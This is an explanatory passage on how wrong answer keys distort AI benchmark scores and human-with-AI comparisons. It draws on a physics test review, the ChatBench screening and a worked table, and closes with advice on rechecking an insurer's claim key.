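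Errors in the answer key matter more as the AI improves, because they account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. Suppose 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong. A person who is truly right 60% of the time will have about 43 answers marked wrong, only about three of them because of the faulty key. An AI that is truly right 98% of the time will have about seven marked wrong, about five of them because of the faulty key.

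For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions from six widely used physics tests to see why AI systems had failed them. In the three tests that drew on existing exercises and exams, they examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the AI. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad marking. In one case, an automatic marker gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

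After the review, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of expert-written questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, while the set shrank from 202 questions to 116. These scores correspond to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the rise came from removing questions. For this set, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the questions it passed may have had faults too, and reviewing only failures can hardly lower the score.

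Chang and colleagues screened the ChatBench questions in a similar way. They started with questions that other researchers had already checked for errors, then ran OpenAI's o1 model on them and inspected those where its answer differed from the key. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it could miss an error in the key if o1 gave the same wrong answer.

A faulty key can also distort the comparison between people with and without AI, especially if the key contains a mistake that people often make. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a wrong answer in the key:

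| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 sound questions | 54 | 81 |
| Right on the 10 faulty questions | 4 | 9 |
| Match the wrong key on the 10 faulty questions | 5 | 1 |
| True score | 58 | 90 |
| Score under the faulty key | 59 | 82 |

The AI actually raises the score by 32 points, but the test measures a gain of only 23 because people working alone get credit when they make the same mistake as the examiners.

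The insurer can guard against this by having new assessors recheck every claim on which the assistant or most handlers disagreed with the key, plus a random sample of the claims, including ones that everyone seemed to get right. The assessors shouldn't know who gave which answer. The insurer should apply each correction to all three conditions and report the results under both the original and the corrected key. The assistant and the handlers using it are eight points apart, so errors in the key on a few of the 40 claims could change which appears better.
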